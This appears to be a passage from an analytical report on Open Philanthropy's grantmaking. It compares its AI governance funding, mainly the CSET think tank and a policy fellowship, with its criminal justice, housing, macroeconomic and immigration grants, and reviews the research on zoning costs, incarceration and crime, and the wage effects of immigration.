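He lacked intermediate goals that would clearly improve the outcome. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but it might also increase the risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics more cooperative by increasing economic growth, or it might leave people with less time to prepare for dangerous systems.

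Muehlhauser called this problem "sign uncertainty" because reaching the goal could have either a positive or a negative effect.

He used two imaginary grants of $1 million to show how a risk of harm lowers a grant's expected value. The first has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. The second has the same chance of success, but also a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. It is twice as likely to do good as harm, but its expected value is half that of the first, at (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000.

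Cutting the first grant's chance of success from 40 to 20 per cent would have had the same effect. In general, a grant with a probability *p* of doing an amount of good *B* and a probability *q* of doing an amount of harm *H* has an expected value of *pB* − *qH*. To see when a funder should reject such a grant, suppose the funder's bar, the least benefit it will accept for its money, is 30 units per $1 million. This figure and the numbers below are invented, except those in the first and third rows, which are Muehlhauser's. Every grant in the table costs $1 million and has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit.

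| Chance of harm | Size of harm (units) | Expected value (units) | Result with a bar of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 40 | Above the bar |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | Exactly at the bar |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | Does some good on average, but below the bar |
| 40% | 100 | 0 | No better than doing nothing |
| 20% | 200 | 0 | No better than doing nothing |
| 20% | 300 | −20 | Worse than doing nothing |

A funder can therefore turn down a policy grant that it expects to do good on average, because the money would do more good elsewhere. It should also turn down a grant that usually does good if the rare harm is large enough. In the last row, success is twice as likely as harm, but the harm is three times as large as the benefit.

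The arithmetic also shows why AI's enormous stakes did not settle whether to fund policy work. In ordinary hits-based giving, a larger potential benefit makes up for a smaller chance of success, but uncertainty about whether a policy would do good or harm can cancel this advantage. If a law is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, its expected value is zero, and it remains zero if both figures rise to a million.

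However, uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm can make research very valuable. Suppose a study could show in advance whether Muehlhauser's second grant would do harm. The funder would then make the grant only if it would not, and the expected value would rise from 20 units back to 40. If the chance of harm were 40 per cent, the expected value would rise from zero to 40. On these assumptions, a funder that is unsure whether a grant will help or harm should pay for research before it pays for a campaign, provided that research can answer the question.

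Muehlhauser used the example only to explain the idea, and he did not estimate how likely any real AI policy was to do harm. Staff had similar worries about immigration and monetary policy. Muehlhauser wrote that he had encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, such as technical AI research. He did not compare AI governance with the US policy causes, so the argument does not by itself show that a campaign for AI regulation was a worse bet than Fed Up.

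The bar for funding was also uncertain. Muehlhauser mentioned the funder's traditional "100x bar", but staff were still working out what threshold to use for grants motivated by longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The AI grants were longtermist, so nobody outside the organisation could work out which AI policies fell short of the bar, or by how much.

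Muehlhauser was willing to fund field-building, training and advice for governments and companies, and research into which goals were worth pursuing. He was also willing to fund "research and advocacy" for goals that staff had come to think would help, such as making more people aware of how hard it is to be confident that an advanced AI system is safe. But staff had no concrete list of such goals, because their views on what would help were still changing.

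### Hard to answer, or simply neglected?

In 2021 Muehlhauser explained, in a personal capacity, why he was struggling to find enough good AI governance grants. He saw three bottlenecks. Perhaps only a few thousand people worldwide shared the longtermist outlook, and fewer still had the skills to work on AI governance. Those who did could not agree on which intermediate goals would do more good than harm. It was also difficult to design research projects that would help settle this if the researchers did not share that outlook.

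These problems made one another worse. If Open Philanthropy had had clear goals, it could have paid almost any competent group to pursue them, whatever the group's outlook. Because it lacked them, it needed researchers who could work out the goals, and they were scarce. Most of its AI governance money had in fact gone to people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, were not longtermists.

He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. They disagreed even on whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely, and he thought there might be less agreement than a few years before. He did not require a consensus before spending large sums, but he took the lack of one as a sign that the basic questions were unresolved. Meanwhile, he advised longtermists to consider building skills and credibility for a period when governments and companies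 would make the most important decisions about AI. He thought this period would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

Karnofsky gave similar advice in his "most important century" essays. In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), he contrasted people who mainly fear that a race to build powerful AI will end badly for everyone with people who mainly fear that the wrong country or company will win it. Actions that look important to one group often look "actively harmful" to the other. For example, helping one's own country build AI faster makes sense only to the second group. Karnofsky therefore ended the series, in *Call to vigilance* (2021), without the usual call to action. He urged readers to do whatever seemed robustly good and otherwise to prepare for a time when it would be clearer how to help.

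One reader of Muehlhauser's post, who had helped governments make long-term decisions, thought that setting goals was neglected rather than hard. The reader had seen almost none of the usual first steps, such as a published list of possible goals or exercises in which participants act out different futures. Staff at several research institutes had said that nobody was doing this kind of policy research. The reader had also found it fairly easy to come up with sensible goals. One was to ensure that people making decisions about AI were well equipped to do so, for instance by requiring clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI systems.

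Muehlhauser agreed that little of this work was going on at any one time. But he said people had done a fair amount of it privately over the years, and had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already share their conclusions. Even the goal of making governments better informed about AI lacked general support. Some critics expected it to make little difference rather than to do harm.

Outsiders cannot check this reply, because the earlier work was not public. In criminal justice and housing, staff had published their reasoning and doubts, so critics could argue with them. Muehlhauser also answers only part of the objection. Private papers by a handful of people are a weak test of whether a question can be answered, especially for a funder that could afford $55 million for a single think tank. Open Philanthropy had already funded that think tank to make government better informed,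 without waiting for the experts to agree that this would help.

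## What the grant records show

Although Open Philanthropy wrote cautiously about AI, by the end of 2022 it had committed more money to AI governance than to housing, immigration and macroeconomic policy combined. Only criminal justice had received more. But most of the AI money on record paid for research, training and advice, while in housing, criminal justice and macroeconomic policy, groups campaigning for particular changes received large grants.

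### Money for the four US causes

The criminal justice programme closed in November 2021. Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, put its grants at more than $130 million over six years. They also announced about $50 million over three and a half years to launch Just Impact, the independent fund that took over the work, bringing the total to at least $180 million. Sempere counted $199.6 million in the grants database for 2013 to 2021. This count starts two years earlier, which explains some of the gap, and the rest may be because the $130 million figure is a minimum. The trade publication Inside Philanthropy gave a higher figure, over $250 million, in *With More Donors on Board* (2021), but this covers grants the team had "given or advised on" and so includes other donors' money.

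Open Philanthropy's *Macroeconomic Stabilization Policy* gives a total of 39 grants worth more than $26 million. The page is undated but describes the US work as having ended in 2021. Two European groups, Dezernat Zukunft and Positive Money Europe, account for about $9 million of the grants on Open Philanthropy's list. If the total and the list cover the same grants, about $17 million went to work on US policy. Some of the European money may date from after 2022.

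Open Philanthropy reported 44 land use grants totaling more than $20 million, again without a date. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Land Use Reform"* lists eight grants from 2023 and 2024, worth $1.9 million. If the undated total includes them, land use grants had reached about $18 million by the end of 2022.

There is no published total for immigration grants. The 24 on Open Philanthropy's list add up to $14.8 million. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Immigration Policy"* includes two more from 2021, one of $1.07 million for a study of migration from the countryside to cities in Kenya and one of $600,000 for work on high-skilled immigration to the United States. Together, the 26 grants total $16.5 million, and the last was made in November 2022.

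### Money for AI governance

In 2020 Open Philanthropy published a list of 37 grants it had made since 2015 at least partly in the hope of helping AI governance. Muehlhauser estimated how much of each grant served that purpose. He put 22 grants at more than 90 per cent, four at between 35 and 90 per cent, and 11 at less than 35 per cent. The last group includes grants to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. He called the estimates guesses and said they played no official role in budgeting.

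The list leaves out the amounts, but two large grants show that AI governance had received at least $60 million by the end of 2020. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University think tank, received $55 million in 2019, and at least 90 per cent of that, or $49.5 million, counts as AI governance funding. OpenAI received $30 million in 2017, and at least 35 per cent of that, or $10.5 million, counts towards the total.

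CSET received another $8 million from Open Philanthropy in January 2021. In August it received $38.9 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. A grant for a fellowship programme added $2.9 million in January 2022. Together with the $60 million, these grants come to about $110 million.

This figure leaves out the other 35 grants on the 2020 list and any further AI policy grants from 2021 and 2022. It may also include a little non-AI funding, because CSET did some work on other technologies and the fellowship also covered biosecurity. But the total stays above $100 million even with only 90 per cent of CSET's later funding and without the fellowship.

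| Area | Grants to the end of 2022 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | About $200 million | The count stops at 2021 |
| AI governance | More than $100 million | Amounts are missing for most of the smaller grants |
| Macroeconomic policy | About $26 million, of which about $17 million was for the United States | Some European grants may be later |
| Housing | $18 million to just over $20 million | The published total has no date |
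| Immigration | $16.5 million | Includes migration projects with little connection to US policy |

The figures are Open Philanthropy's commitments rather than grantees' spending. Much of the money for Just Impact and CSET was for work after 2022.

AI's lead over the three smaller causes depends on CSET, which received nearly 90% of the $110 million. AI policy grants were much smaller before 2019, totaling at most about $3.5 million in 2017, excluding the OpenAI grant.

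### The think tank at Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET, which would study how new technologies affect national and international security, beginning with AI. The grant was large by Open Philanthropy's standards, partly because a new centre needs a long commitment.

Its director, Jason Matheny, had led the US intelligence community's research agency and was a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. Other founding staff had worked at the Central Intelligence Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had advised policymakers and other funders on AI as an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's staff believed that Matheny broadly shared their interest in doing as much good as possible and was respected in Washington.

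CSET's main tasks were to follow technological developments in the countries that most concerned US officials, write reports and briefings with practical policy options, and prepare staff and students for important policy jobs.

CSET was nonpartisan, but Open Philanthropy's staff thought national security officials often cared too much about keeping a technological lead and too little about accidents or unintended arms races. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy who wrote the report *Technology Roulette*, shared this view, and Open Philanthropy had already paid for outreach about his report. It wanted CSET to make officials better informed, and hoped this would lead them to worry more about these risks.

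The grant page lists no bill, rule or treaty for CSET to promote, and Open Philanthropy staff expected CSET to communicate carefully to avoid prompting premature regulation. They also wrote that they would need to reconsider their support if Matheny left. By the time CSET announced its larger grant, Dewey Murdick had succeeded Matheny, and Open Philanthropy's total commitment had nearly doubled.

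CSET reported in that announcement that it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. Former employees were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, and reports from the White House and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had cited its research. The announcement was a press release. The jobs and citations it lists suggest that CSET had the access to government its funder had hoped for, but they don't prove that CSET changed a decision.

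### The Technology Policy Fellowship

In 2021 Open Philanthropy also began placing people in policy jobs itself. Its Technology Policy Fellowship trained people interested in AI or biotechnology and helped them find full-time work in Washington at a federal agency, congressional office or think tank. Applicants did not need policy experience. Fellows going to agencies and think tanks would train part-time for eight weeks, at about seven hours a week, and those going to Congress would train full-time for three weeks. Placements lasted 6 or 12 months and were renewable.

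Fellows placed in Congress could expect to research technology issues, build coalitions and draft legislation. Open Philanthropy was thus willing to pay people who might help write AI laws, but the members of Congress they worked for would decide what those laws should do.

Open Philanthropy still had some influence through its choice of fellows. The Effective Altruism Forum announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, asked for applicants who sufficiently shared the funder's longtermist priorities and had social skills and some relevant expertise. Knowledge of how Congress works mattered less, because the training could supply it. The organisers hoped some fellows would stay in policy work in Washington. Others might move to AI governance jobs at technology companies or effective altruist organisations, where the organisers expected their better understanding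 of US policymaking to help.

Open Philanthropy says the first class had 15 fellows. It recommended $2.87 million for them, or about $190,000 each, including payments to some host organisations and the cost of running the programme. It later stopped running the fellowship.

### What kinds of work the grants paid for

The table gives an example of each kind of policy work in each area, where the records contain a reasonably clear one. Ballot measure campaigns appear with lobbying because US tax rules treat voters as lawmakers on those measures.

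| Kind of work | Criminal justice | Housing | Macroeconomic policy | Immigration | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Angela Hawken's project on trials by public officials, $200,000 | None found | Economic Policy Institute, $700,000 | Center for Global Development, $1 million | GovAI, a research group at Oxford |
| Training | Ayni Institute, for activists, $110,000 | None found | None found | None found | Technology Policy Fellowship, $2.9 million |
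| Advice | Pew's work with state governments, $3 million | Urban Institute meeting on land use, $98,000 | Urban Institute, on federal help for states in recessions, $50,000 | Federation of American Scientists, $600,000 | CSET, $55 million |
| Campaigns | Alliance for Safety and Justice, $10 million | California YIMBY, $2 million | Fed Up, $600,000 | MoveOn Civic Action, for Syrian refugees, $375,000 | None found |
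| Lobbying and ballot measures | None found | California YIMBY, to plan a possible ballot measure, $200,000 | Employ America Action Fund, $1 million | None found | None found |

Open Philanthropy described its $10 million grant to the Alliance for Safety and Justice as support for the group's "state-level criminal justice reform advocacy". Its $200,000 grant to California YIMBY was for preliminary planning of a possible ballot measure, so it does not show that Open Philanthropy funded a ballot campaign.

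The macroeconomic grants mostly funded advocacy. The 25 most recent include about $10.2 million for American groups. Of this, $7.4 million went to Employ America, its Action Fund and the Center for Popular Democracy, which ran the Fed Up campaign. Employ America also produced research, but its purpose was to argue for full employment.

Open Philanthropy helped launch Employ America in April 2019 with $300,000, three months after the CSET grant. By then, its staff had become less confident about what the Federal Reserve should do in the short term, but they still thought the work was worth supporting, especially with the next recession in mind. Similar doubts about which AI policy was right led them to pay for advice.

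The contrast between funding campaigns in US policy and funding research in AI holds for three of the four US policy causes but is much weaker for immigration. About $6 million of the $16.5 million in immigration grants went to think tanks and researchers. Another $4.7 million paid for running or studying migration programmes, including one that helped Haitians get seasonal farm work in the United States. The International Refugee Assistance Project received $3.8 million, some of it for advocacy.

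Some AI grants came close to advocacy. Besides the outreach for Danzig's report, Open Philanthropy funded two 2020 publications on how to check that advanced AI systems are safe, one of the few goals Muehlhauser had named as worth advocating. In 2016 it also made a grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns and brings lawsuits. Muehlhauser estimated that between 35 and 90 per cent of that grant served AI governance. None of these AI grants was comparable to the multimillion-dollar grants for housing and criminal justice campaigns.

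### What the records may miss

The public lists record some payments differently. Open Philanthropy recorded two grants to Employ America in 2021, totalling $1.25 million, while Good Ventures' *Employ America — General Support (2021)* shows only $750,000. The other $500,000 presumably came through another body, perhaps the Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, which draws on tax filings, lists $17.9 million from the fund to the Accountable Justice Action Fund and about $3 million to California YIMBY in 2024 and 2025. Comparable payments for AI lobbying before 2023 could be missing from the published grant lists, as could personal political donations by Moskovitz and Tuna. But Open Philanthropy published its grants to the Employ America Action Fund and MoveOn Civic Action, so it did not routinely hide gifts to groups that could lobby freely.

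Some caution about the descriptions is also warranted, because staff at CSET, Employ America and the Alliance for Safety and Justice reviewed the pages about their own grants before publication, and charities have a legal reason to prefer words such as "research" and "education" to "lobbying". The CSET page still contains frank doubts about the grant, so the review did not remove everything unflattering.

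Many grants also fit more than one category, especially those for general support, which a group can spend on whatever it likes. For example, a $2.5 million grant to Color Of Change, a racial justice group, was meant for campaigns to hold prosecutors to account and for work connected with the film *Just Mercy*. But Sempere found that the grant equalled half the group's budget for a year, so it probably helped to pay for other activities too.

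CSET is the hardest grantee to classify because it combined research, advice and training, and its size means the classification affects the whole comparison. Open Philanthropy spent several times as much on AI advocacy as on housing advocacy if any attempt to influence officials counts. But the public records contain no large AI grant before 2023 for advocacy in the narrower sense of pressing for a particular change in law or government practice.

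## What research showed about the policies being promoted

Open Philanthropy may have paid for campaigns on housing and criminal justice, but mostly for research and advice on AI, because it had better evidence that the policies it favoured in those two causes would do good. Economists had studied zoning, prisons and immigration for decades, and staff could use their work to estimate what reform might achieve. However, some of that evidence was weaker than it looked, and the most thorough check of the criminal justice evidence came after the grants had begun.

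### How much zoning adds to the price of a home

Zoning rules differ so much between cities that their strictness is hard to measure directly. The economists Edward Glaeser, Joseph Gyourko and Raven Saks worked out their effect from prices instead. In the reasoning GiveWell (2015) quotes, competing builders who can add as many floors as they like to a block of flats will keep going until one more floor costs as much as it sells for. If a height limit stops them earlier, the selling price can stay above the cost of another floor. The economists treated this gap, which no government collects, as a "zoning tax".

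For houses, they calculated the zoning tax by subtracting the construction cost and the value of the land from the sale price. They inferred the land's value from how much more buyers paid for a larger plot. In San Francisco, the average house was worth $418,890 in 1998, and the zoning tax was 53.1 per cent of that, or about $222,000.

The economists had figures for 21 metropolitan areas from 1998 and 1999. In ten, including Houston, Detroit and Philadelphia, they found no zoning tax. The highest rates after San Francisco's were in San Jose (46.9 per cent), Los Angeles (33.9 per cent) and Oakland (32.1 per cent). In the main text of the report, Coefficient Giving describes these rates as the amount by which regulation raises prices, but they are shares of the final price. The difference is large in San Francisco, where a tax of 53 per cent of the price means houses sold for more than twice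 the cost of the building and land.

Staff then multiplied the rates for five expensive areas by the total rent tenants paid there. The amounts below are rounded, so the columns do not add up exactly.

| Metropolitan area | Zoning tax as a share of price | Rent paid in 2014 ($ billion) | Implied extra rent ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 33.9% | 34.2 | 11.6 |
| San Francisco | 53.1% | 14.6 | 7.7 |
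| New York | 12.2% | 50.0 | 6.1 |
| Washington, DC | 21.9% | 13.4 | 2.9 |
| Boston | 18.6% | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| All five | 24.8% | 121.9 | 30.2 |

The result, about $30 billion a year, is rough. It applies tax rates from the late 1990s to rents from 2014, and assumes that zoning adds the same share to rents as to house prices. It also leaves out San Jose, where the same method would add $2.8 billion. More importantly, most of this money is a transfer from tenants to landlords rather than a loss to society.

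To estimate the real loss, staff considered the homes that zoning had prevented anyone from building:

- The existing homes in the five areas were worth about $6.5 trillion. Staff assumed that without the zoning tax, prices would fall by 27 per cent, reducing the value of the same homes to about $4.8 trillion.
- A 1980 study of tenants in Pittsburgh and Phoenix suggested a price elasticity of about −0.4, which means that a 1 per cent fall in price raises the demand for housing by about 0.4 per cent. Demand would therefore grow to 0.73<sup>−0.4</sup> ≈ 1.13 times its current level. The extra 13 per cent of housing would be worth about $620 billion.
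- Some of the people who would live in this extra housing would pay almost today's price for it, and others barely more than it costs to build. On average they would gain about half the difference. The total loss is therefore ½ × 0.13 × $1.7 trillion, or about $110 billion.

Staff rounded this to $100 billion. It is a one-off sum, because they started from the value of the homes and not from a year's rent. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki later presented it as a loss of over $100 billion every year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, $110 billion is equivalent to about $5.5 billion a year, much less than the $30 billion that tenants pay in extra rent.

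### The cost of zoning to the whole economy

High rents also keep people away from cities where they would earn more. In a 2014 draft, the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti estimated that this reduced US output by more than $2 trillion a year. They modelled what would happen if wages in six expensive areas, including New York and San Francisco, returned to their 1964 level relative to wages elsewhere. Output would be 14.1 per cent higher, but about 65 per cent of American workers would have to live in a different metropolitan area. Staff found this so unrealistic that they treated the estimate as an upper bound.

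In *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, Hsieh and Moretti (2019) concluded that housing restrictions had lowered US growth by 36 per cent between 1964 and 2009. They also estimated that looser rules in New York, San Francisco and San Jose alone would have made the US economy 8.9 per cent larger in 2009 if people could move freely, or 3.7 per cent larger if moving was harder.

In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan noticed that these totals did not match the growth rates in the same article, as he explains in *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation* on Bet On It. If annual growth rises from 0.795 to 1.49 per cent for 45 years, the economy ends up (1.0149 / 1.00795)<sup>45</sup> ≈ 1.36 times as large as it would have been. The gain is therefore 36 per cent, not 8.9 per cent, and the 3.7 per cent figure should have been about 14 per cent. Hsieh and Moretti agreed that they had made these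 mistakes and had therefore understated their results.

In *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, a comment that shares the original article's main title, Greaney (2026) tried to reproduce the 3.7 per cent gain but found that the model predicted a fall in output. Greaney traced the discrepancy to errors in the computer code. The results also depended on the unit in which the model counted people, which should make no difference. After Greaney fixed this, looser rules raised output in the model, but by roughly a hundredth of what Hsieh and Moretti had reported. Hsieh did not accept the critique, and Caplan published Hsieh's negative referee report on it in Bet On It's *Hsieh Replies to Greaney*.

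Other economists have made estimates between these extremes. *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply* (Glaeser and Gyourko, 2018) found that estimates varied widely with the model and its assumptions, but put the cost of restrictive rules at 2 per cent of national output or more. Open Philanthropy's case for housing reform does not depend on which estimate is right, because staff had not used the 2014 figure as their best guess. But anyone who had taken that figure at face value would have greatly overestimated what a housing campaign could achieve.

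### Do looser rules lead to more homes?

More recent research has questioned whether regulation explains as much about housing as the funder believed. According to Glaeser and Gyourko (2025), the ability to add new homes in the United States has declined significantly over the past fifty years. Schuyler Louie, John Mondragon and Johannes Wieland compared US cities and concluded that limits on supply did not explain the differences in how prices and the number of homes had grown. If regulation is the main obstacle, cities with strict rules should build less than lenient ones when demand grows, and their prices should rise faster.

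In *Response to Furth (2025)*, Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) answer several objections from Furth. One was that they had measured demand by the growth of a city's total income, which itself depends on how many homes the city allows. They reject this outright. Another was that they should have looked only at very large cities. Even if their findings are right, the zoning tax could still be real. It measures how far prices exceed costs at one moment, while they studied how prices changed over time, and a city can remain expensive without becoming more expensive.

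Researchers also disagree about whether "upzoning", which means allowing denser building, produces more homes. In *Reply to "A Critique of an Urban Studies Article"*, Stacy, Freemark and Lo (2026) defend their earlier study of such reforms against four critics. The two sides differ over how to measure the reforms and their effects. Builders might not use a new permission if construction is too expensive or other rules still block them.

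These disputes are mostly about whether housing reform does a lot of good or only a little. If it does only a little, the funder has wasted some money, which is the kind of failure that hits-based giving allows for.

### Whether fewer prisoners means more crime

In criminal justice, the funder faced a greater risk of doing harm, because crime might rise if its grantees succeeded in reducing the number of people in prison. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, recalls in *Reasonable Doubt* (2017) that staff asked themselves, "what if we're wrong?" He began to look into the question at about the time Chloe Cockburn arrived to run the programme in 2015. He admitted that it might seem strange to start making grants while still questioning the evidence for them, but argued that it can be reasonable to act on what one knows while continuing to learn.

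*The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman 2017) considered only randomised experiments and "quasi-experiments", in which something close to chance affects who goes to prison and for how long. For example, some courts assign cases more or less at random to judges who differ in severity. The review excluded simple comparisons between people with long and short sentences, which would be misleading because those with long sentences may have committed worse crimes and might be more likely to offend again anyway.

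He reviewed about three dozen studies and obtained or reconstructed the data and code for eight. When he repeated the analyses, he found significant problems in seven of the eight and substantially reinterpreted four. He concluded that even the best research on prison and crime was less reliable than it appeared, including the studies he could not check.

Roodman divided the effects of prison into those that come before, during and after a sentence. The threat of prison may deter people from crime before any sentence begins. One study of California's "three strikes" law, which imposes long sentences on repeat offenders, implied that lengthening sentences by 10 per cent reduced crime by about 1 per cent. Roodman doubted even this small effect after re-examining the data.

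Prisoners cannot commit crimes outside during their sentence. Roodman found good evidence for this effect in California, which in 2011 began to lock up fewer people for less serious offences. He estimated that each year of imprisonment avoided led to 6.7 more property crimes, including 1.2 vehicle thefts. In another post for Open Philanthropy, he acknowledged that reversing mass incarceration would increase crime if these two effects were the only ones.

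His conclusion therefore depended on what happens after release. Prison may teach people a trade or treat their addictions, but it may also introduce them to other criminals and make jobs harder to find. In Washington, DC, Donald Green and Daniel Winik studied drug defendants who came before stricter or more lenient judges by chance. Those with the stricter judges spent more of the next four years in prison, but were at least as likely to be rearrested during that time. Five studies compared prison's effects on crime during and after imprisonment in the same setting. In four of them, extra crime after release at least cancelled out the crime prison had prevented.

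Roodman's best estimate was that modest reductions in the US prison population would not change the amount of crime outside prison, but he stressed that this was uncertain. Because he worked for an organisation that was promoting such reductions, he also set out the strongest case against his view, using the original results of studies he had criticised. In that case, cutting the prison population would increase crime, and he compared the harm from that increase with the benefits of the cuts.

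He put the benefits at $92,000 for each year of imprisonment avoided, in 2010 dollars. Taxpayers would save $31,000, less $5,000 for the food, housing and services that prisoners receive. He valued a year of freedom at $50,000, half the $100,000 he assigned to a year of life, and added $16,000 for higher earnings during and after the time that would have been spent in prison. He estimated the cost of the extra crime at $27,000 ($22,000 in the introduction) or, in the worst case he considered, $92,000, at which reform would roughly break even.

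Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from burglary. For the lower estimate, Roodman added up victims' losses and put the cost of a burglary at $1,700. The higher estimate came from a survey in which people supported paying about $100 per household to reduce burglary by 10 per cent. That reduction meant 0.004 fewer burglaries per household each year, so the implied cost of one burglary was $100 / 0.004 = $25,000, or about $32,000 in 2010 dollars. Roodman distrusted this method because most people do not know how many burglaries happen near them.

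The value placed on a prisoner's freedom matters as much. If that value is zero, the benefits fall to $42,000, which is still more than the lower estimate of the cost of crime but less than half of the higher one.

Two of Open Philanthropy's first criminal justice grantees, Mark Kleiman and Angela Hawken, had evaluated a promising programme in Hawaii that responded to probation violations with swift and certain punishment. Roodman's review also reported that attempts to repeat the programme in five places on the mainland mostly failed to produce the same benefits.

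The funder could not rely on the review for all its criminal justice work, because some grants paid for campaigns to change how prosecutors behave. When prosecutors stop bringing certain charges, they reduce the chance of any punishment, but most of the deterrence studies Roodman relied on were about longer sentences. His evidence on the certainty of punishment came from probation and the collection of court-ordered payments, so it does not show what happens when prosecutors drop whole categories of cases.

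### Immigration and the Mariel boatlift

Open Philanthropy's staff investigated the possible harm from immigration before making most of their grants in that area. Roodman also wrote the review that Karnofsky presented in 2014. Most studies in it found that when immigrants' share of the workforce rose by 10 percentage points, the earnings of people already in the country changed by between −2 and +2 per cent.

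Roodman gave several reasons why the effect might be so small. Immigrants spend money as well as earn it, which creates demand for other people's work. Businesses build more offices and factories when there are more workers. Immigrants also often do different jobs from existing residents, so new builders can create work for architects and managers. The people most likely to lose out are earlier immigrants with similar skills. A later version, *The domestic economic impacts of immigration* (Roodman 2020), concluded that the average long-term effects were "probably zero at worst".

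The best-known test came in 1980, when Fidel Castro allowed people to leave Cuba from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 people sailed to the United States, and half settled in Miami, enlarging its workforce by about 7 per cent within months. In 1990 the economist David Card compared Miami with four other cities and found little sign that its workers had suffered. In 2015 another economist, George Borjas, challenged this result. He looked only at men who had not finished high school, the group most similar to the new arrivals, and found that their wages had fallen by 10 to 30 per cent relative to those in other cities.

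In GiveWell's *Why a new study of the Mariel boatlift has not changed our views* (2015), Roodman repeated both analyses and explained why he still held his original view. Borjas had found the largest falls in a survey that reached only about 20 such men in Miami each year, while a larger survey showed a smaller decline. Women's wages, which Borjas had left out, if anything rose. Roodman also thought the men's wages had declined gradually over many years rather than suddenly after the boats arrived. But he came to doubt Card's study more as well, because Miami went through two recessions and an influx of drug money around that time.

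Borjas answered some of these points. He had excluded women because so many were entering the workforce at the time that their average wage might have changed for other reasons. In a 2016 paper, he also objected that some critics had included workers aged 16 to 18. Most workers that age were still at school, so they counted as people without a diploma even though many would soon have one.

Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt then pointed out that the share of black men in Borjas's Miami sample from the smaller survey had jumped from 36 to 63 per cent. Black men earned less on average, so this alone could have produced an apparent fall in wages. *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* replied that the jump appeared in the figures for 1979, before the boatlift, and that the share then stayed roughly constant until 1983 while wages fell sharply. After one adjustment for race, Borjas still found that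 wages in 1984 to 1986 were 29 per cent lower in the smaller survey and 11.5 per cent lower in the larger one.

However, the adjustment can change the answer. In a supplement to their work, published by the Center for Global Development, Clemens and Hunt allowed the pay gap between black and other workers to vary by city and education. The data were then consistent with a fall in wages of 5 to 8 per cent, but also with no fall. The sample is too small for the boatlift to settle the question.

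Even if Borjas is right, the harm was limited, since by his own account the wages of Miami's high school dropouts had fully recovered by 1990. Roodman's review covered 17 studies, and he noted that removing Card's did not change the overall picture. He also considered it beyond serious doubt that people who moved from poor countries gained enormously. Immigration affects more than wages and jobs, but on these the funder had good reason to think any losses would be much smaller than the migrants' gains.

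### What there was to study in AI

Open Philanthropy's published case for caution about AI contained no comparable measurements and drew instead on a survey of when researchers expected machines to do most human jobs, Karnofsky's own forecast of transformative AI, and historical analogies such as the programme to dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. The forecasts may help a funder decide how urgent the problem is, but neither they nor the analogies show whether a particular law would reduce the danger.

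The lack of measurements was partly unavoidable. To measure a policy's effect, researchers usually need to compare similar people or places under different policies. Economists could compare San Francisco with Houston, or defendants who happened to face different judges, and they could measure outcomes such as prices or arrests. A global catastrophe caused by AI would leave no unaffected country for comparison, and the systems that staff feared most did not yet exist.

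Some nearer-term worries were easier to test. Karnofsky had suggested that regulation might slow useful technology or drive research abroad. If one country adopts stricter rules than its neighbours, researchers can check whether companies and scientists leave. As governments introduce AI rules, researchers can also check whether developers test their systems more thoroughly or report more accidents. Even when such studies show that a rule changes behaviour, they cannot easily show that it makes a catastrophe less likely.

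The worst case was harder to estimate for AI policies than for prison reform. Roodman could take the reading of the prison evidence least favorable to reform and find that reform would still roughly break even. Muehlhauser had no similar evidence on AI policies. When a funder cannot estimate the worst case, it can reasonably ask for stronger arguments before campaigning for a policy.

Staff had not insisted on good evidence before funding campaigns outside AI. They made their first criminal justice grants about three years before Roodman finished his review, and supported the Fed Up campaign despite doubts about which interest rates would be best. In criminal justice, they could expect evidence within a few years and change course if it was unfavourable, but they had no reason to expect this in AI.

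Studies of a policy's effects also don't measure whether a campaign can get the policy adopted. At $92,000 for each year of imprisonment avoided, the $10 million grant to the Alliance for Safety and Justice would have paid for itself by preventing about 109 years of imprisonment in total. Roodman's review cannot show whether the group's campaigns prevented that many, or whether the states would have changed their laws without the campaigns. The $30 billion figure for extra rent also doesn't show how much of that rent a group such as California YIMBY could eliminate.

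## Cost-effectiveness calculations and the rising standard for US policy grants

Open Philanthropy's staff wanted at least $100 of benefit for every $1 they spent on US policy, and in 2019 they began to think the figure should be closer to $1,000. This change weakened the case for the US policy grants but did not apply to AI.

### Why $100 for every $1

The standard came from a comparison with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty. Staff believed GiveDirectly could use very large sums well for decades, so they saw little reason to make grants that would do less good per dollar.

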